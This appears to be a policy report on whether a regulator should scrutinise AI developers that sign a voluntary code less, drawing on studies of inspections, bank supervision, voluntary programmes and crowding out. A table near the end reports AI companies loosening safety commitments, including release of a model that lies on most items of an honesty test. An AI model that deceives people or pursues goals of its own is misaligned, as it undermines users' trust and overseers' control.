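Of the tax and inspection studies here, this one is the most relevant to rewarding adherence, because the regulator treats each plant according to its own record. But the simulations changed only the fines and the burden of being a high priority violator, not the inspection policy, so they do not show what more frequent inspection would achieve on its own.

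The estimates suggest that more scrutiny without higher fines would achieve less. For the average plant, spending a quarter as a high priority violator was as bad as a fine of $10,900, on top of the extra inspections and fines. The researchers think this may reflect damage to the plant's reputation and its relations with neighbours. An inspection was as bad as a fine of about $8,200, but that estimate was too imprecise to rule out zero, and some types of plant seemed to benefit from inspections. The Commission's statement offers developers outside the Code more scrutiny but not higher fines for the same breach, which is the part of the American system with the less certain effect.

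The EPA's system also differs from the Commission's in what a firm must do to get lighter treatment. A plant has to fix its violations, which is close to adherence, and signing a statement of intent would not help it. The nearest equivalent for the AI Office would be to base scrutiny on past findings and relax it only after the developer shows it has fixed the problem.

As in Harrington's day, official records may overstate compliance. The data list plants as compliant in 95.6% of quarters, but regulators inspect a compliant plant only about once every three years. The model also assumes that plants correctly anticipate how the regulator will respond. This is reasonable for a system that has run for decades, but AI developers have no such experience with the Commission.

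### Bank supervision

Banks resemble AI developers more than factories do. A few large companies carry risks that could hurt everyone else, the risks are hard to measure, and supervisors spend much of their time on meetings, requests for internal reports and arguments about risk management. Like the AI Office, a bank supervisor often begins with informal warnings and imposes public sanctions only if the bank fails to act.

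Supervisors normally give most attention to banks that are big or in trouble, so closely supervised banks may look worse than others for reasons unrelated to supervision. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) addresses this problem using the geography of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. Its twelve regional banks each supervise the bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks) in their own district, and officials drew the district boundaries under a law passed in 1913. Banking has shifted between districts since then, and at the end of 2014 the largest company in the St Louis district had assets of $26 billion, compared with $2.6 trillion for the largest in the New York district.

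Each regional bank supervises the largest companies in its district most closely. A company that is among the five largest in its district, or close to the fifth in size, gets about twice the supervisory hours of a similar company that ranks lower in a different district. The researchers matched each of these top-ranked companies to two similar ones in other districts and compared them between 1991 and 2014, using 2,959 quarterly observations of top-ranked companies.

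The more closely supervised companies were safer. The share of their loans in or near default was about a quarter lower, though the difference was only weakly significant. Their earnings fluctuated 40% less, and they were less likely to have extremely high rates of bad loans. They were about as profitable as the others and grew no more slowly. In the working paper, Hirtle and colleagues estimated that each 20% increase in supervisory hours was associated with a 9 to 10% fall in earnings volatility.

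Most of the benefit appeared when the industry was in trouble. In normal years the two groups looked much alike, and Liberty Street Economics (2020), the New York Fed's research blog, also stresses the benefits during downturns. An AI regulator should similarly expect that close supervision of developers might look like a waste after several quiet years, even though its main use is to limit what happens in a bad one. Bank failures were too rare for the researchers to study directly, so they used bad loans and unstable earnings as warning signs. There are not yet any agreed warning signs of similar quality for AI models.

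The study can't show how supervisors made the difference. Hirtle and colleagues suggest that frequent questions may strengthen a bank's risk managers in arguments with colleagues who want quick profits, and that supervisors may pass on good practice from one bank to another. Both could happen at an AI company, where the safety team's influence over a release date may depend on whether someone outside will ask about it. This supports using requests for information, as long as the people who ask understand the answers and follow up. Bank supervisors do this continually, which may be why their scrutiny seems to achieve more than a letter from the tax office.

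The result has several limitations. The comparison leaves out the largest American banks, which most resemble the leading AI developers, because no bank of similar size ranks low in another district. The largest top-ranked company with a match had assets of just under $100 billion. The researchers also could not rule out that top-ranked banks differ in other ways, such as the value of their local market position. Finally, a delayed release may hurt an AI developer in a race more than slower growth hurts a bank, so the finding that supervision did not harm growth may not carry over.

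Banks were selected for closer supervision by their size relative to their neighbours. A bank could not earn lighter supervision by lending carefully, and of 353 companies that ranked in a district's top ten between 1991 and 2014, only five changed districts. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of sustained attention from any effect of rewarding good conduct. Firms sometimes stay small to avoid a rule, but that is a separate problem.

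Bank supervisors also adjust their attention to conduct. Companies with poor supervisory ratings got two to three times as many hours as those with the best ratings, which banks presumably dislike and try to avoid. But the researchers excluded this variation because they could not have told whether extra hours made banks riskier or riskier banks drew extra hours. The study therefore supports close, continuous supervision of large developers, but offers no support for reducing it as a reward. If fewer hours raise risk just as more hours lower it, a signatory that got a fifth less attention would have to do noticeably more safety work of its own to stay as safe as before.

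## Programmes that gave lighter scrutiny to firms that joined

American safety and environmental regulators have several times offered companies less scrutiny in return for voluntary extra work, an offer similar to the one the Commission now makes to AI developers. These programmes are the closest precedents for the Code, but the effects of most are hard to judge because careful firms may be more likely to join, which researchers call self-selection. For example, if ten of twenty developers test their models carefully and only those ten sign a code, signatories will have fewer accidents than the others even if signing changed nothing.

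In the tax model, lighter scrutiny was worth far more to a developer that skipped its safety work than to one that did it. A programme may therefore attract firms that neglect safety, and this self-selection can make it look useless even if it improves their conduct.

### The Maine 200

Linden (1997), in *Maine Top 200*, recounts that in the early 1990s the head office of the workplace safety agency OSHA honoured its Maine office for finding the most violations and levying the most fines. Yet in 1990 Maine's rate of workplace injury and illness was 63% above the national average. A full inspection of a large employer took six to nine inspectors at least three months, and when they returned years later they saw little improvement.

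In early 1993 the office listed the 200 employers with the most serious injuries and illnesses, among them paper mills, hospitals and the retailer L.L. Bean. Each employer could either stay under the old system and go on a "primary inspection list" for frequent and rigorous inspections, or join a programme known as Maine 200, inspect itself and fix what it found. OSHA would not fine members for violations they were making a good-faith effort to remove. All but two of the employers joined.

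Each member had to inspect its premises against OSHA's standards, write a plan within 30 days, remove the hazards within 12 months and report its progress every quarter. Its employees had to help write the plan and carry it out.

Inspectors still visited a random selection of members' sites, but now to check whether each company was keeping to its own plan. After four years they had made 447 visits to the 190 remaining members, more than two per company, and had found only three companies that were not following their plans. Each visit consisted of a walk-through and a review of the plan, which is far less scrutiny than three months on site.

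In the first two years, employees of member companies found about 180,000 hazards, and their employers corrected 70% of them. OSHA's inspectors had found 34,000 violations in the previous eight years, across thousands of Maine workplaces. People who work in a mill know where its dangers are, and an AI developer's engineers know their model better than any examiner will. But a safety evaluation too weak to find anything is harder to spot than a missing machine guard, because recognising it takes expertise.

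Injuries are a better measure than companies' own counts of hazards. Compensation claims by injured workers fell by 47% at member companies and by 27% across all Maine employers. Members accounted for about 45% of the state's injuries, so if the statewide figure includes them, claims at other employers fell by about 10%.

That gap is large, but not all of it can be attributed to the programme. Nearly every employer joined, so members cannot be compared with similar employers that refused. OSHA had picked employers with bad records, and an unusually bad record tends to improve by itself. Injury rates were also falling across the country. Conway and Svenson (1998), in *Occupational injury and illness rates, 1992–96*, found declines of 20% to 30% or more in many industries. They attributed these to changes in the law prompted by rising compensation costs, and to growing awareness of hazards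 among unions, employers and insurers. About a third of Maine 200 members saw no fall in their overall injury and illness rates.

At least one firm joined and did not keep its commitment. ISHN's *News roundup* (2000) describes how OSHA investigated DeCoster Egg Farms in January 1996 after hearing that it was reneging. OSHA alleged locked exits, unguarded machinery and undrinkable water, and imposed $3.6 million in penalties on a plant with estimated sales of just over $40 million. The penalties were close to 9% of sales, about three times the AI Act's ceiling. OSHA learned of the problem from reports it received rather than from the company's own filings. A similar tip about an AI developer would have to come from someone who knew how the company tested its models, usually an employee.

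In Maine, OSHA also tried to remove officials' incentive to stop examining firms they expected to comply. It had rewarded inspectors for citations and fines, and assumed that those who found no violations had not looked hard enough. It began instead to judge its field offices on whether injuries fell. An AI regulator would find this harder to copy, because there is no yearly count of the catastrophes that a developer's safeguards prevented.

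### The national version

President Clinton announced in 1995 that the approach would go national. Under a memo from OSHA (1996), the agency's offices could offer qualifying employers a lower priority for inspection, inspections of limited scope and faster technical help. OSHA described such programmes as "enforcement based" but said they gave employers a choice.

A directive from OSHA (1997) created the Cooperative Compliance Program. OSHA listed the roughly 12,000 surveyed workplaces that reported at least seven serious injuries or illnesses a year per 100 full-time workers, and told them to expect an inspection by the end of 1999. A workplace that joined the program would have at most a 30% chance of inspection over the two years, or 10% if it was small and also took advice from a state consultant. OSHA would use a table of random numbers to choose which participating workplaces to inspect.

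The directive addressed some ways a firm could misuse the offer. About 500 workplaces could not join because their injury rates were extreme, or were very high and accompanied by serious offences, such as wilful violations or violations linked to a death. An employer that dropped out went back on the primary list, and OSHA could send back one that broke its promises. However, OSHA set no target for reducing injuries, partly because a workplace that encourages people to report injuries may look worse at first. An AI regulator that counted reported incidents would have the same problem.

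Most employers accepted OSHA's offer to join its cooperative compliance programme. Charles Jeffress, the head of OSHA, wrote in Job Safety & Health Quarterly (1998) that more than 10,000 had signed up. He wanted fewer than 3,500 inspections to have "the impact of 12,000 visits", according to *Cooperative compliance program deemed success*.

OSHA could not have carried out this threat against every employer. When a court suspended the programme, OSHA fell back on a plan to inspect 3,300 workplaces, as many as it had the staff for. If all 12,000 employers had refused to join, each would have had little more than a one-in-four chance of inspection, no higher than the maximum for those who joined. The threat worked because each employer expected the others to join, which would leave OSHA enough inspectors for any that refused. The AI Office would not need to rely on such expectations, because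 so few large developers are outside the Code.

Nobody learned whether the national programme reduced injuries. According to *DOL defends partnership program in court* (1999), 87% of invited employers had accepted, but a court suspended the programme in February 1998, before any inspections of those employers could begin.

### The 1999 ruling

Business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce had sued, arguing that OSHA should have published a draft of the directive and invited comments, as American law requires for most binding rules. OSHA replied that the programme was voluntary, because an employer that declined would face no penalty, only an inspection that OSHA was entitled to make anyway.

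In *Chamber of Commerce v. United States Department of Labor* (1999), the D.C. Circuit appeals court looked at the directive's practical effect instead of its form. Judge Ginsburg wrote that the programme's voluntary form was "but a veil for the threat it obscures". OSHA did not deny that an inspection could burden an employer as much as a fine. The agency had said it wanted to "leverage limited OSHA resources", which the judges took to mean using its power to inspect as pressure.

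American agencies can skip consultation for rules about their own procedures, and OSHA claimed that exception. The court answered that OSHA was asking members to do more than the law required. A member's safety programme had to cover all hazards, whether or not a legal standard applied to them, and follow voluntary standards, industry practice and suppliers' safety recommendations. The judges added that OSHA could have made a plausible case if the programme had merely let an employer replace an OSHA inspection with an equivalent one of its own.

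OSHA also argued that the directive was a general statement of policy, which needs no consultation either. But a policy statement leaves officials free to decide each case, and under this directive OSHA would inspect every employer that stayed out. OSHA admitted in its brief that inspectors had no discretion. The court therefore cancelled the directive but left OSHA free to issue it again after consulting. It did not decide the Chamber's other claim, that the inspections would violate the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches. The dissenting judge, Silberman, agreed that OSHA should have consulted but thought the case belonged in a lower court.

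The ruling did not stop OSHA from targeting dangerous workplaces for inspection. Relias Media's *OSHA program finally dies in federal court* reports that Alexis Herman, the labor secretary, said those inspections would continue. The court had objected to OSHA using inspections to impose new duties without the required consultation.

The American ruling has no force in Europe, where the EU has its own limits on unequal treatment, but its reasoning is relevant to any voluntary code that a regulator backs with inspections. On the points that decided the case, the Commission's position looks safer than OSHA's. The Commission's use of "may" leaves officials discretion, the Code adds no legal duties, and the stated reason for extra requests is a need for information. A developer could still argue that some of the Code's detailed commitments go beyond the Act, and that staying out is so burdensome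 that signing is not a free choice.

The same caution weakens the incentive. If the AI Office announced that it would examine every non-signatory each year but only one signatory in ten, developers could calculate what signing was worth, but the policy would look much more like the directive that the court cancelled. A safer design would follow the judges' hint and let a developer replace the Office's examination with an equivalent one. For example, the Office could do less of its own testing on any developer whose outside laboratory sent its results directly to the Office.

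### Relief that the regulator said it would not give

In 1991 the EPA asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995. It invited 10,167 companies to join this programme, called 33/50, and 1,294 accepted. Each company that joined filed a plan, which nobody could enforce. The EPA promised publicity and technical help, but said the programme was "enforcement neutral", meaning that a company's decision to join or stay out would not affect how much scrutiny it received.

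Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, tested that promise with data on 319 manufacturers and their 1,257 plants from 1989 to 1995. The companies that joined were much larger than the others and already under closer watch. In the two years before the programme, joiners averaged 13 inspections and non-joiners fewer than three, and 42% of joiners had faced an enforcement action, compared with 10% of non-joiners. After allowing for size, industry and several other differences, a past enforcement action raised the chance of joining by 12 percentage points. Companies with more to gain from lighter scrutiny were more likely to volunteer, regardless of what the EPA had said.

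Regulators did give lighter scrutiny to companies that joined. Innes and Sam estimate that by 1995 joining had cut the number of inspections at a company's plants by 37% and the likelihood of an enforcement action by 44%. A separate method gave a 26% fall in the chance of any inspection during a year.

These figures compare what happened to joiners with what would have happened had they not joined. The raw changes are smaller. Regulators inspected 32% of joiners' plants in an average year before the programme and 30% afterwards, while the share for other companies rose from 25% to 28%. Joiners were still inspected slightly more often than other companies, but the gap narrowed from seven percentage points to two.

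The evidence on pollution is less settled. Innes and Sam estimate that joining reduced companies' releases by more than 45% of their 1990 level. Because joiners might have cut pollution anyway, the researchers modelled the decision to join and used the result to correct the comparison. The correction made a statistically significant difference, which suggests that self-selection affected the comparison. However, the correction depends on assumptions about unmeasured differences between companies, and nobody can check those assumptions directly.

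Between 70% and 85% of the reduction came in 1992, the programme's first full year, but inspections did not fall noticeably until 1993. Companies seem to have cut releases early in the hope of lighter scrutiny, which regulators then gave them. Many may instead have pledged cuts they had already arranged, although joiners had cut less than other companies, in proportion to their releases, before the programme began.

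Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?*, reached the opposite conclusion about pollution. They studied 197 companies that had joined, comparing the 126 plants that made their own commitment to the EPA with 1,908 plants that did not. Between 1991 and 1995 the committed plants cut their releases by 46% and the others by 43%. After adjusting for other differences, the researchers detected no effect of commitment. This comparison could miss an effect if head offices had ordered cuts at every plant, but the researchers also found no effect in a larger sample of 8,583 plants, which included plants whose parent companies had not joined.

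Even the simple averages differ between studies. In Innes and Sam's sample, joiners cut releases by 50% and other companies by 34% over those four years. In Vidovic and Khanna's sample of publicly traded companies, the figures were 42% and 44%. The two samples cover different companies, and Innes and Sam weighted chemicals by toxicity. Researchers disagree about the effect of this programme even though it had a fixed list of chemicals, a common baseline and compulsory public reporting. The Code has none of these, so they will find it much harder to agree on its effect.

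The evidence on inspections is stronger and matters more for the AI Office. The EPA had promised to treat companies neutrally, yet regulators were gentler with those that cooperated. Officials supervising AI developers may do the same with signatories, whatever the official policy. Publishing examination figures for signatories and non-signatories would show whether this happens.

### Companies that report their own violations

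Under its Audit Policy, the EPA also reduces fines for companies that find their own violations, disclose them promptly and correct them. A company that uses the policy has to admit a specific breach, which reveals more about its conduct than joining a programme does.

Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, asked whether these admissions reliably identify companies that police themselves well. Regulators evidently thought so, because they shifted enforcement away from the companies that disclosed. Those companies later improved both their compliance and their environmental performance, and Toffel and Short concluded that the lighter scrutiny was warranted.

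In an earlier version of the study, Toffel and Short separated plants by their past record. Plants with clean records that committed to policing themselves had fewer accidental releases of toxic pollution afterwards and also received less scrutiny. The researchers found no such evidence for plants with a history of problems. Reducing scrutiny of every company that came forward would therefore be justified for those with clean records but probably not for the others.

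Self-selection matters less in this study if the purpose is to decide whom to inspect. Perhaps the disclosing companies had new managers who had already decided to clean up, so disclosing did not cause the improvement. Their disclosures would still help an official identify companies that need less watching, but would not show that the offer had made anyone behave better. The AI Office has to consider both whom to inspect and whether such an offer improves behaviour. It might reasonably use a developer's record of frank disclosures to decide where to look, even if the prospect of lighter scrutiny didn't cause any extra safety work.

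Companies also choose what to admit. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004) compared the violations that companies disclosed under the policy with those the EPA detected. The disclosed violations were typically relatively minor, and were more likely than the detected ones to be failures to report something. An AI developer could likewise report a late document and say nothing about a skipped evaluation. Admissions of minor faults are still useful, because a company has to look for problems before it can report any, but they are weak grounds for examining the developer's model less.

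### Performance Track

For nearly a decade, the EPA called the National Environmental Performance Track its flagship voluntary programme. It was for companies that already did better than the law required. Innes and Sam list its rewards, which included public recognition, less frequent reporting, more flexible air permits and quicker reviews of water permits. After five years the EPA described the programme's 400-odd members as "leading the way toward a cleaner, safer environment".

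Coglianese and Nash spent several years checking these claims and found no evidence for them, as they report in *Performance Track's Postmortem* (2014). They could not show that members were top environmental performers. Members stood out most for how much they engaged with government and community groups. The programme therefore picked out companies that were good at dealing with regulators but did not necessarily pollute less.

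The Code might attract developers in much the same way. A company with a large policy team in Brussels will find it easy to sign, sit on the taskforce and write a well-written Framework. A smaller developer with better safeguards but no policy staff might not sign. If the AI Office treated willingness to take part as a sign of safety, it would tend to examine the wrong companies.

Performance Track also stayed small. The Regulatory Review's *Are Voluntary Environmental Programs the Answer?* (2014) reports that the programme had 547 members when it closed, although the EPA had recruited hard and the country has hundreds of thousands of major polluting facilities. The table compares how many companies or workplaces joined each programme.

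| Programme | Invited | Joined | What refusing meant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maine 200 | 200 | 198 | Frequent and rigorous inspections |
| Cooperative Compliance Program | About 12,000 | More than 10,000 | Certain inspection within about two years |
| 33/50 | 10,167 | 1,294 | No change, according to the EPA |
| Performance Track | Facilities nationwide | 547 at closure | No change |

The programmes asked for different things, so the threat of inspection does not explain all of these differences. It very likely explains much of them, since the OSHA programmes asked for a good deal of work and still signed up almost everyone. High membership does not prove better conduct. When nearly every company joins, the regulator can no longer use membership to identify the careful ones and needs another way to do so. The Code is already close to this point among the leading American developers.

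### Dutch tax agreements and Responsible Care

The Dutch tax authority offers large companies written agreements under a scheme called horizontal monitoring. A company tells the authority about doubtful tax positions as they arise and keeps good internal controls. In return, the authority gives it quick answers and audits it less afterwards. De Simone and colleagues modelled this type of scheme. A committee chaired by Leo Stevens reviewed the Dutch version in 2012. It supported the idea but found too little data to tell whether the agreements had improved compliance.

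Self-selection is a particular worry here, because a company with nothing to hide gives up little by disclosing its tax positions early. The scheme may still save the authority work by letting it examine these companies less. But a tax office has usually audited a company for years before deciding to trust it, while the AI Office would be trusting developers it has never examined.

Responsible Care went further and involved no regulator. The American chemical industry launched it in response to the 1984 gas disaster at Bhopal in India, and members promised to follow a code of environmental and safety practice. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with other chemical companies at a time when the industry did not punish members that ignored the code. Members improved no faster than the others, and if anything more slowly. Companies could benefit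 from the reputation the code gave the industry without doing what it required.

The Code is in a stronger position than Responsible Care was because the AI Act backs it with duties and fines, but that helps only if the AI Office checks what signatories do.

### What separated the programmes that changed conduct

In *Motivating without Mandates*, Coglianese and Nash review voluntary environmental programmes and conclude that the most effective ones depend on regulatory threats and community pressure. When studies do find an effect, it is usually small. The OSHA programmes had the strongest threat, and Responsible Care and Performance Track had almost none. The 33/50 programme falls between them, because companies apparently expected relief, though nobody had promised it.

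A threat can explain why companies join a programme, but something else has to make them do the work after they join. In Maine, that was a list of tasks with deadlines, which inspectors could check by walking round the building. They made these checks at random, more than twice per company. Performance Track had a more demanding image, but its members differed from other companies mainly in their relations with officials.

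Past conduct also mattered. OSHA kept the worst offenders out of its national programme, and Toffel and Short found that self-policing was effective only at plants with clean records. The Code lets a developer with a record of serious incidents sign on the same terms as any other. Until the AI Office has its own findings, a thorough first examination of each signatory would have to take the place of a record.

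The support for these features is uneven. The Maine programme has the most appealing account of success but the weakest evidence, because researchers had no comparison group. The careful statistical work covers 33/50 and the Audit Policy, and it shows more clearly that regulators reduced their scrutiny than that companies improved as a result. No regulator in these cases assigned the offer at random.

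OSHA's other voluntary programmes have the same gap. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Workplace Safety and Health* that employers and workers at nine sites spoke well of the programmes, but that OSHA lacked the data to say how effective they were. OSHA had only just begun to evaluate them, and some of its records were too inconsistent for comparisons. The AI Office can avoid this problem with little effort if it starts now. Before it reduces scrutiny for anyone, it could record which evaluations each developer ran, how long they took and what the results were, for signatories and non-signatories alike.

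## Evidence on whether scrutiny weakens the will to comply

Most of the evidence so far treats safety work as something companies do because a regulator might catch them skipping it. But some people at AI companies would do it without a regulator because they believe the risks are real, and they argue for more testing against colleagues who want to release the model. If scrutiny makes these people care less, a regulator could lower effort at the companies that were doing the most. Economists call this crowding out, meaning that outside pressure weakens a person's or firm's own motive to comply.

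The objection that scrutiny weakens the will to comply is serious because it concerns companies that act from conviction rather than calculation alone, and these companies do things no examiner can verify. An examiner can establish that a developer's staff spent two weeks trying to make a model misbehave, but not whether they tried hard. If staff start doing only what examiners check, the public loses the best part of their work, while the developer's record with regulators in Brussels looks better than before.

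### How pressure could backfire

The simplest explanation is that people come to see a penalty as the price of breaking a rule. Someone who feels guilty about breaking it may stop feeling guilty once they can pay to do so.

Pressure can also signal distrust. In *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation*, Bénabou and Tirole (2003) analysed incentives offered by a manager, teacher or parent who knows more than the worker or child. The offer reveals some of what the manager knows, so the worker may conclude that the task is worse than he thought or that the manager doubts his ability. A developer that receives a third round of questions might similarly infer that officials think it is hiding something, or that most of its competitors are skipping the work.

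Scrutiny can also reduce the credit that companies get for good conduct. Bénabou and Tirole, in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, assume that people do good partly to earn the good opinion of others or to think well of themselves. Rewards and punishments create doubt about why someone did a good deed, and the resulting loss of credit can reduce good deeds by more than the incentive adds. An AI company that publishes a costly evaluation today can tell customers and recruits that it did so voluntarily, but under close supervision outsiders will assume that it had to.

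Depending on the case, the harm may come from a penalty small enough to pay without regret, from singling a company out, or from everyone knowing about the pressure. Examining every developer, or choosing developers by lottery, imposes no penalty and accuses no one, though it may still reduce the credit developers get for volunteering.

### Late parents and a laboratory test of distrust

The best-known evidence comes from private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) counted how often parents collected their children late at ten centres over 20 weeks in 1998. From the fifth week, six of the centres, chosen at random, fined parents 10 shekels (under $3) per child for being ten or more minutes late. A baby-sitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour.

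At those six centres, late pickups rose from an average of 8 a week before the fine to about 16 while it applied. The researchers cancelled the fine at the start of week 17, and the average over the last four weeks was almost 19. At the four centres without a fine, the average fell from 10 to about 8.

Parents may have come to see lateness as a service they had paid for. Gneezy and Rustichini also suggest that parents may at first have feared a drastic penalty, such as the centre expelling their child, because the contract did not say what would happen if they were often late. They learned from the fine that the worst penalty was 10 shekels, and they still knew this after the fine ended.

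If parents came late because the fine showed them how mild the consequences were, the AI Office faces a similar risk. Developers do not yet know how it will react to a weak safety framework. If its first few findings lead to nothing worse than another letter, developers will learn to expect little more, and a stern speech later will not change that. The explanation that parents treated the fine as a price applies less well to developers. A parent who paid the fine had settled the matter, but a developer that answers a request for information gains no permission to breach the rules, and its answers may expose the breach.

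Staff at the centres were already noting the names of late parents before the fine, so it added a charge without increasing monitoring. Gneezy and Rustichini also accept that a very large fine might well have made every parent arrive on time.

Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested distrust more directly in a laboratory experiment, *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006). One participant chose how much to give up to benefit another, who could first impose a minimum or leave the choice open. Most people gave less to someone who had imposed a minimum than to someone who had trusted them, and participants who imposed a low minimum ended up worse off on average than those who imposed none. Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner repeated the experiment in 2012 and found the same reaction, but it was usually too weak to outweigh the gain from the minimum. Both experiments are only loosely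 comparable to scrutiny, because a minimum restricts what someone can do, while an examination only reveals it.

### A church tax that nobody enforced

A church tax in Bavaria, Germany, gives a cleaner test, because its collectors had never checked payments against income tax returns, though they had the right to. Protestants there owe their local church between 5 and 100 euros a year, depending on income. The church writes to them each May, and they work out for themselves what they owe. In *Extrinsic and Intrinsic Motivations for Tax Compliance*, Dwenger, Kleven and colleagues (2014) compared payments with tax returns for 35,603 people and found that 20.9% paid at least what they owed and most of the others paid nothing.

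In 2012 the church sent randomly chosen members different letters, some of which announced that it would check 10%, 20% or 50% of payments. People who had underpaid the year before became almost 30% more likely to raise their payment, but their total unpaid amount fell by less than 3% because most still paid nothing. People who had already paid at least what they owed showed no statistically significant change in behaviour. Nor did they pay less when a different letter told them that nobody would check. In the published version, Dwenger, Kleven and colleagues (2016) conclude that external and internal motives did not crowd each other out.

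This is the best evidence against the objection, because the researchers knew who had been paying without any pressure and could see how a threat affected them. But an honest church member lost nothing if the church compared his payment with his tax return. An honest developer still has to answer the regulator's questions, and it may lose its conviction after several years of doing so.

Crowding out did appear in a related experiment by Boyer, Dwenger and Rincke, in which letters informed people that a church levy was legally a tax. The letters weakened the motivation of people who had little to begin with and had no effect on the strongly motivated. This is the opposite of the objection's claim that the most committed have the most to lose.

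Rewards worked less well than threats. Some letters offered people who paid at least 5 euros a chance to win a cash prize or be thanked by name in a newspaper advertisement. According to J-PAL's *The Role of Extrinsic and Intrinsic Motivations for Tax Compliance in Germany*, underpayers offered a reward were 16% less likely to increase their payment, while people who already gave more than they owed became more generous. Dwenger and colleagues suspect that a reward makes a legal duty look voluntary. The European Commission runs some risk of the same effect when it offers "increased trust" to developers that follow a voluntary code, since the duties behind the code are binding on everyone. It would be safer to present lighter scrutiny as the result of good evidence than as a reward for joining.

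Clear instructions worked better than either. When the church shortened its letter and put the legal duty, the rates and the deadline on the front page, underpayers became 65% more likely to raise their payment. In *How to Improve Tax Compliance*, De Neve, Imbert and colleagues also found, in five experiments covering all income taxpayers in Belgium, that simpler letters raised compliance and threats raised it further. Appeals to civic duty had no effect on average and backfired with most taxpayers.

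More than half of the Bavarians who met their obligation paid exactly what they owed, to the euro. Dwenger and colleagues take this as a sign that many people want to obey the law for its own sake. Such people need to know exactly how much they owe. A dutiful AI developer has no equivalent target, because the law does not specify how much testing is enough. A clearer requirement might lead it to do more than another request for information would.

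One of the church's letters, which resembled differential scrutiny, said that the church would check half of the people who paid 10 euros or less and nobody who paid more. Among those whom the threshold could influence, this raised payments about one and a half times as much as threatening to check half of everybody. So the rule effect, in which people behave better to avoid an examination, exists outside the laboratory. But the extra payments were concentrated just above 10 euros, where the checks stopped, although many members owed 25 euros or more.

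### Firms that promised to police themselves

There is less evidence on companies. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) studied which American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 kept a promise to regulate themselves. Plants were more likely to keep it when regulators watched them and their competitors heavily, and when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of sanctions.

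The first result is hard to square with the idea that watching a company destroys its goodwill. The second looks more like crowding out, but it could have a more ordinary explanation. A plant that makes a promise under threat may only want to placate the regulator and may never have meant to keep it. In that case, the threat led an unmotivated plant to make a promise rather than weakening a motivated plant's will to comply. Regulators do not threaten plants at random, so the data cannot easily separate the two explanations.

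Both explanations raise the same worry about the Code. The Commission's statement puts pressure on developers while they are deciding whether to promise, then offers lighter monitoring to those that do. On Short and Toffel's evidence, the Commission would do better to ask without pressure and then monitor closely. Maine's safety inspectors did use a threat to recruit employers, but they followed it with more than two visits per company.

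Plants with poor compliance records were less likely to keep their promise. Toffel and Short found much the same for plants that reported their own violations. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can draw on companies' own motives but cannot replace enforcement.

### Persuasion first

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite had already built a theory around companies with mixed motives in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They advised regulators to begin with persuasion, which is cheap and does not insult companies that mean well. If a company does not respond, the regulator escalates to warnings, then fines, then revoking its licence, and eases off if the company puts things right. They drew this as a pyramid, with most cases resolved by persuasion at the base. Persuasion works because companies know the regulator can escalate.

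The Commission's powers escalate in roughly this way, from informal talks to withdrawing a model from the market. Differential scrutiny also resembles responsive regulation in that the regulator treats a company according to its conduct, and the company can earn back easier treatment.

The Commission's approach departs from Ayres and Braithwaite's theory, in which the regulator assumes that every company is willing to comply until it shows otherwise. A developer that declines to sign a voluntary code has broken no rule, yet the Commission's statement leads it to expect more questions from the outset. A careful developer that declined for legal reasons is the sort of company that might take offence.

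Under responsive regulation, the regulator also escalates its response to what it finds, whereas differential scrutiny changes how closely it looks. An official can visit a company every month and still be friendly and slow to punish. The theory depends on regular contact, since a regulator that rarely looks will not know when persuasion has failed. So the theory supports gentle handling of cooperative developers but gives little support for examining them less.

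Leniency has a drawback too, because a developer that weighs the costs and benefits of complying has little reason to comply if few findings lead to a fine. Ayres and Braithwaite would reply that regulators should stop being lenient as soon as a company refuses to correct the problems they found.

### What AI developers have to lose

If developers were doing a lot of safety work voluntarily, even a small amount of crowding out would be a serious loss. The leading companies did write safety frameworks before any law required them, and at a 2024 summit in Seoul they promised world leaders to follow these frameworks.

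Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes what happened when some of these promises got in the way of a product. It comes from The Midas Project, an advocacy group that tracks changes to companies' safety policies. Such a group naturally reports broken promises more than kept ones, but this one also gives the companies' explanations.

| Company | Commitment | What happened | The company's explanation |
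|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Not to release a model that lies more than 50% of the time on an honesty test | A week after publishing the rule in August 2025, it released a coding model that scored 71.9% | The rule did not apply to a coding model |
| OpenAI | Safeguards against a model pursuing goals of its own, once it rated a model "High" for cyber capability | In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex with that rating, and acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the standard | The wording was ambiguous, and the safeguards were meant for models that can also work alone for long periods |
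| Google | New evaluations when an update brings a material increase in performance | In February 2026 it released an update that more than doubled an earlier model's score on a reasoning test, and pointed to the earlier model's evaluations | The old evaluations applied, and it had also run additional ones |
| Anthropic | To pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds | It dropped the commitment in February 2026 | It could not bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead" |

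Competition, rather than heavy scrutiny from Brussels, weakened the commitments. All of this happened before the Commission could fine anyone under the AI Act's rules for these models. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to design Anthropic's original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". That pressure came from the market, and he did not think it had led the company to make unreasonable decisions.

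The record suggests that developers' own motives sustain a good deal of safety work when it is affordable, but much less when it would delay a release. Scrutiny could crowd out at most the work that developers do from conviction alone, and there seems to be little of that work when a release is at stake, which is when safeguards matter most.

The case that looks most like harm from regulation also involves Anthropic. California's SB 53 requires leading AI companies to publish safety frameworks and follow them. Shortly before it took effect, Anthropic published a separate, much thinner document to satisfy the law and kept its detailed policy as a voluntary one. This could have happened without its staff caring any less about safety. A promise that a regulator can enforce carries more legal risk than a voluntary one, so a company's lawyers will limit what it promises.

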